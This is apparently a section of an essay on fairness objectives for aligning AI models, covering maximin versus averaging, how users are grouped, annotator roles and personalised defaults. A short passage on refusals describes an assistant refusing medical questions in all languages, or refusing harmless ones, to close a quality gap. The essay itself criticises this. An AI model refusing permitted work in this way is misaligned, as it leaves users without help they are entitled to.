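A model's limited capacity can have the same effect when the worst group's score can't improve. For example, the method of Ramesh and colleagues can keep adding weight to a group whose loss can't fall any further. A small model may then serve the other groups worse than it could, without helping the group that gets the extra weight.

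Developers also save several versions of a model during training and choose one to release. A developer who chooses the version with the smallest gap may pick an early one that serves everybody poorly. In the joke experiment, the average error fell over ten rounds of training while the Gini coefficient rose, so choosing by the Gini coefficient would have favoured the earliest version. The largest error also rose, so an early version might have been better for the worst-served user. Developers need the worst group's score to tell whether an early version is better for that group or worse for everybody.

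Refusals are the clearest example for an assistant. Suppose it gives good medical answers in English but poor ones in another language. Refusing medical questions in every language would close the gap. If the poor answers are dangerous, refusing to give them helps the people who would have received them, and maximin can favour that, but it is no reason to refuse in English. A model that learns to refuse the dangerous cases may also refuse harmless questions in both languages, which helps nobody.

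Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. White residents lost the pools, Black residents gained no access to any, and the closure expressed contempt for Black residents. In another case, a county in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. That loss was temporary, and its purpose was to extend a benefit. A developer could likewise hold back a medical feature in every language until it works in the weaker one. That is defensible if the delay leads the developer to improve the feature, but if the developer abandons it, English speakers have lost something and nobody has gained.

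## Who counts as a group, and when adapting to each user removes the conflict

The developer has to compare speakers of different languages to judge whether holding back a medical feature helps anyone. It could instead have divided its users by age, religion or the kind of question they ask. A worst-group objective protects only the groups on the developer's list, and it still averages within each group, as the utilitarian rule does.

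In the hundred-user example, maximin picks policy Q over policy P when the groups are A, B and C. The table also groups the same users in other ways, with everyone's utility unchanged and leximin breaking ties.

| How the developer divides the users | Group averages under P | Group averages under Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 6, 4 | Q |
| A; B and C together | 10, 4.67 | 7, 5.33 | Q |
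| A and C together; B | 9, 6 | 6.63, 6 | P |
| Any number of groups, each with the same mix of A, B and C | 8.4 each | 6.5 each | P |

Merging C into B doesn't change the choice, but it hides most of C's shortfall. The merged group averages 4.67 under P, although a third of its members have only 2. A developer who maximised the overall average while guaranteeing every group an average of at least 4 would now pick P. If the groups have nothing to do with what users disagree about, as in the last row, the worst-group objective is the same as the plain average.

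A group's average lies between the averages of its parts, so splitting a group can lower the worst group's average but never raise it. Maximizing the worst group's average is the same as maximizing average utility when all users are in one group, and the same as maximin over individuals when each user is a separate group. The choice of groups therefore determines how much priority the worst-off users get, much as the exponent does in Arrow's family of rules.

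Large groups can also prevent extreme trades. Under policy T, each user in A lost 2.99 points so that each user in C could gain 0.01, and maximin ranked T above Q. If B and C are one group, the lowest group average is 4.01 under T and 5.33 under Q, so maximin ranks Q higher.

### Demographic groups, clusters and individuals

Demographic groups are the easiest to defend in public. Users know which ones they belong to, outsiders can test how an assistant treats them, and the law protects many of them. But people in the same group may want different answers.

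In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied how raters' demographics affect a trained model. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged answers to prompts about gender. They then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black raters'. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. In each case, the group that had judged the original answers more harshly produced the better-scoring model.

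The way the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect. Compared with no training, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 and using the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158. That 0.084 difference is more than twice the difference between women's and men's feedback. Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples to learn from, but that can't fully explain the difference, because averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229 even though it leaves only one rating per answer, as a majority vote does.

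The study shows that the choice of raters changes the model. It doesn't show that a group is better off with a model trained on its own feedback, because one automated judge scored all the models and no group rated its own.

Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group. Some of the disagreement probably comes from careless rating. To the extent that it is real, each demographic group is a mixture of people with different preferences, and protecting the worst-off group may do little for the worst-off people in it. Combining traits gives narrower groups, but they soon become very small. Dividing 1,095 raters by gender, two political camps, two ethnic groups, two countries and five age bands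 would leave about 14 in each group.

The developer can instead look for clusters of annotators who make similar choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do. These clusters reflect how annotators disagree, but they have no names, so a user can't tell whether any of them includes people like her. That makes a promise to protect the worst-off cluster hard to check. The developer also has to choose the number of clusters, and if it is too low, a small group gets merged into a larger one.

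Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, avoid using groups. They learn a collection of reward functions from anonymous comparisons and require *pairwise calibration*, meaning that if 30 percent of annotators prefer one answer to another, 30 percent of the reward functions must rank it higher. This preserves disagreement about each pair of answers but doesn't show whether the same people are in the minority every time. If two pairs each divide annotators 70 to 30, the same 30 percent may have lost twice, or 60 percent may have lost once. Applying a worst-off rule requires knowing which. Shapira and colleagues also show that a developer can remove extreme reward functions and keep the calibration, but those functions may represent the people a worst-off rule is meant to protect.

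At the other extreme, treating every person as a group makes the objective very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose 1,000 users all have a true utility of 6, and the developer measures each one with a standard error of 1. The lowest measurement will typically be about 2.8, so training would favour someone who is no worse off than anybody else. In Ali and colleagues' study, each person rated only five answers, far too few to identify the most dissatisfied person reliably.

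Rawls also had to define groups. In *A Theory of Justice*, he judges institutions from a few representative positions, mainly those of the equal citizen and of people at different levels of income and wealth. He suggests that the least advantaged could be everyone with about the income of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median, and admits that the choice is partly ad hoc. Fixed traits such as race and sex define further positions when institutions assign unequal basic rights based on them.

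A developer could adapt this test by listing a group when the assistant itself puts the group's members at a disadvantage because of something they can't easily change. Speakers of a language the model handles badly would qualify, but people who like short answers would not. The test leaves some borderline cases, but the developer can state it publicly and defend it, which is harder to do with a cluster.

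### One prompt or all of a user's dealings

The developer must also decide whether to take the minimum across users for each prompt or after averaging each user's results. Suppose two users each ask one question about cooking and one about law. One policy gives the first user 9 and the second user 2 on cooking, and the reverse on law. Another gives both users 4 on both questions. If the developer takes the minimum for each prompt, the second policy wins by 4 to 2. If it first averages each user's results, the first policy wins by 5.5 to 4, and both users would choose it too.

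In general, for groups $g$ and prompts $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_g u_g(\pi,x)\right] \;\le\; \min_g \mathbb{E}_x\left[u_g(\pi,x)\right]$$

The two sides are equal if the same group is worst off on every prompt. The more often the worst-off group changes from prompt to prompt, the more the per-prompt version gives up to prevent losses that would have evened out anyway. Rawls's concern with people's prospects over a whole life also favours averaging first.

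Batch size can unintentionally determine which minimum training raises. In the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, each update helps the group with the lowest average score on the current batch of prompts. With a large batch, this raises the lowest group average across all prompts, but with one prompt per batch it would raise the lowest group score on each prompt.

Averaging the quality of a user's answers first is a mistake when a good answer can't make up for a bad one. For example, fifty excellent recipes don't make up for telling someone the wrong dose of insulin. A developer could average over ordinary requests and set a separate minimum standard for answers that could cause serious harm.

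The average should also reflect the questions each group asks. Suppose a group scores 1 on medical questions and 7 on everything else. If the developer tests every group on the same prompts, 5 percent of them medical, this group averages 6.7. But if 40 percent of its members' questions are medical, its real average is 4.6, and it may be the worst-off group even though the test doesn't show it.

### Whom an annotator stands for

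All these calculations treat an annotator's judgement as information about how well an assistant serves some group of users. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that developers use annotators in three different ways, often without saying which:

- *Extension*: annotators apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge.
- *Evidence*: annotators supply evidence, either about facts or about what the community thinks.
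- *Authority*: annotators represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves.

Coyne puts OpenAI's work on GPT-3 in the first category. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when choosing annotators they favoured people who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. A worst-group objective makes little sense here because when annotators disagree, at least one has misjudged what the designers want, and prioritising the least satisfied annotators would reward the mistake. The same is true when annotators supply evidence about facts. Screening for agreement may also remove people whose preferences differ most from the designers', and the objective can't protect a group that is missing from the data.

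The objective makes more sense when annotators are evidence of what different users want. Coyne distinguishes a *representative* pool, which matches the population's proportions, from a *diverse* one, which contains a wide range of people. The utilitarian rule needs a representative pool, or weights that correct for an unrepresentative one, because group sizes affect the total. Maximin needs a diverse pool with enough people from every group, in any proportions.

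If annotators have authority, we need to decide what procedure is fair. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", which must be a random or representative sample of the public because nobody elected it. Such a body usually settles disagreements by majority rule, which people accept more readily when those who lose one vote can win others. A group that loses on nearly every prompt has a stronger complaint than one that loses only some of the time.

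Annotators may not know which role they have. A woman in Ali and colleagues' study who called an answer toxic might have meant that it would hurt her, that most people would find it offensive, or that no assistant should say it. Coyne thinks such vague instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. He recommends separating the questions, so that experts might judge accuracy while a representative sample decides what counts as offensive.

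### When every rule recommends the same policy

So far the developer has had to give everyone the same policy. Suppose the assistant can instead recognise which group each user belongs to. It can then follow P for groups A and B and Q for group C, which gives the three groups utilities of 10, 6 and 4. The total is 860, compared with 840 under P, and the lowest utility is 4, the same as under Q.

More generally, let $\pi^*$ be a policy that gives each user the answers best for that user, and suppose that this costs nobody else anything. Then for every user $i$ and every other policy $\pi$,

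$$u_i(\pi^*) \ge u_i(\pi)$$

Any policy that gives people different utilities from $\pi^*$ is worse for someone and better for no one, so it is worse by the Pareto principle. The utilitarian rule, leximin, prioritarianism and the Nash product (when all utilities are positive) obey that principle, so they all choose $\pi^*$. The developer doesn't need to compare satisfaction between users or decide how many groups there are. Maximin alone ranks $\pi^*$ equal to Q and R, because the lowest utility is 4 in all three. A rule that only minimises the gap between users' utilities still picks S, which gives everyone 3.

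### How far personalisation works

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a single model to follow preferences stated in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They proved that if one model can serve every such preference as well as a model trained for that preference alone, it is also the best model by the worst-case standard.

Real models fall short of this, partly because training on a fixed mix of preferences neglects the difficult ones. Lee and colleagues therefore change the mix as they train. In each round, they test the model on preferences drawn from the current mix, shift the mix towards those with low scores, and train on preferences drawn from the new mix. They avoid targeting only the worst-served preference, because then only improvement on that preference would count, and the target would jump whenever a different preference became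 the worst. These problems may also help explain why training on the minimum gave disappointing results in Srewa and colleagues' experiments.

The method worked well on Llama-2-7B, an older open model. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model listed some if the prompt put all the weight on helpfulness, added a reminder to check local laws if the weights were equal, and refused if all the weight was on harmlessness. In tests on the BeaverTails dataset, its score on the preference it served worst was higher than the equivalent score for any rival method, including one that trained a separate model for each of eleven preferences. Training took about 9 GPU-hours, compared with 102 for the eleven models. The trained model also followed preferences about a pair of goals it hadn't trained on, and its answers varied over a range four to five times wider than the original model's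 did with the same instructions.

These results show that one model can adjust its answers along a few dimensions with little extra compute. But reward models scored the answers, so we don't know whether users would have been more satisfied. Few people could say what percentage of harmlessness they want, and annotators' disagreements about length, detail and tone mostly fall within the single dimension "helpful". Personalisation can also make answers less accurate for some groups, the problem that Nguyen and colleagues tried to correct.

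### The conflicts that remain

Limited capacity brings back the choice between rules. If a small model can't serve every preference well, or the developer can afford to collect data in only one more language this year, improving the assistant for one group means another group has to wait.

The same happens when the assistant doesn't know who is asking. Suppose a new user belongs to either A or C. Q's answer gives a member of C 2 more points than P's does, and a member of A 3 fewer, so the utilitarian rule switches to Q only if the user is more than 60 percent likely to be in C. Leximin uses Q whenever the user might be in C, because C is the worst-off group even when it always gets Q. The assistant can sometimes avoid the choice by asking, or by giving a short answer and offering a longer one, though both take the user's time.

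Users who never reveal their preferences get the default, and personalisation can change which default is best. Suppose the assistant recognises 65 of A's 70 users and none of C's. If the default switches from P to Q, five of the unrecognised users lose 3 points each and ten gain 2 points each. Q is now the better default under the utilitarian rule, as it is under leximin. So even a developer who cares only about the total should design defaults for the people who depend on them, who may differ greatly from the average user.

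*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model that supports leaving preferences open during training. Under certain conditions, training for one fixed weighting permanently destroys information, so it is better to train without a weighting and let each user apply their own. The conclusion can reverse when people find it too hard to apply their preferences themselves. Someone who struggles to read an assistant's answers may also struggle to write instructions that would make them simpler, in which case a good default helps more than a flexible model.

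OpenAI's published rules rely heavily on defaults, which OpenAI acknowledged in its *Model Spec* (2025) "will not work for all users and contexts". The company revised the document in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Some defaults change only when a user explicitly overrides them, while context alone can displace weaker ones, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under the new version, the model should also use past conversations to work out what a user wants, without overgeneralising from them or overriding the details of a request.

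OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of them is a rule for weighing one user's satisfaction against another's. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a division of authority in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. This division determines whose instruction prevails in a conversation, but not whether a default should suit the most users or those whom a bad default would hurt most.

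Personalisation doesn't help when an answer endangers other people. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a prompt that states the user's preferred balance of harmlessness and helpfulness and then asks how to make a bomb. If the user could set harmlessness to zero and get instructions, the bomb could hurt other people. Neither a sum over users nor a minimum over groups of users counts those people unless they also use the assistant.
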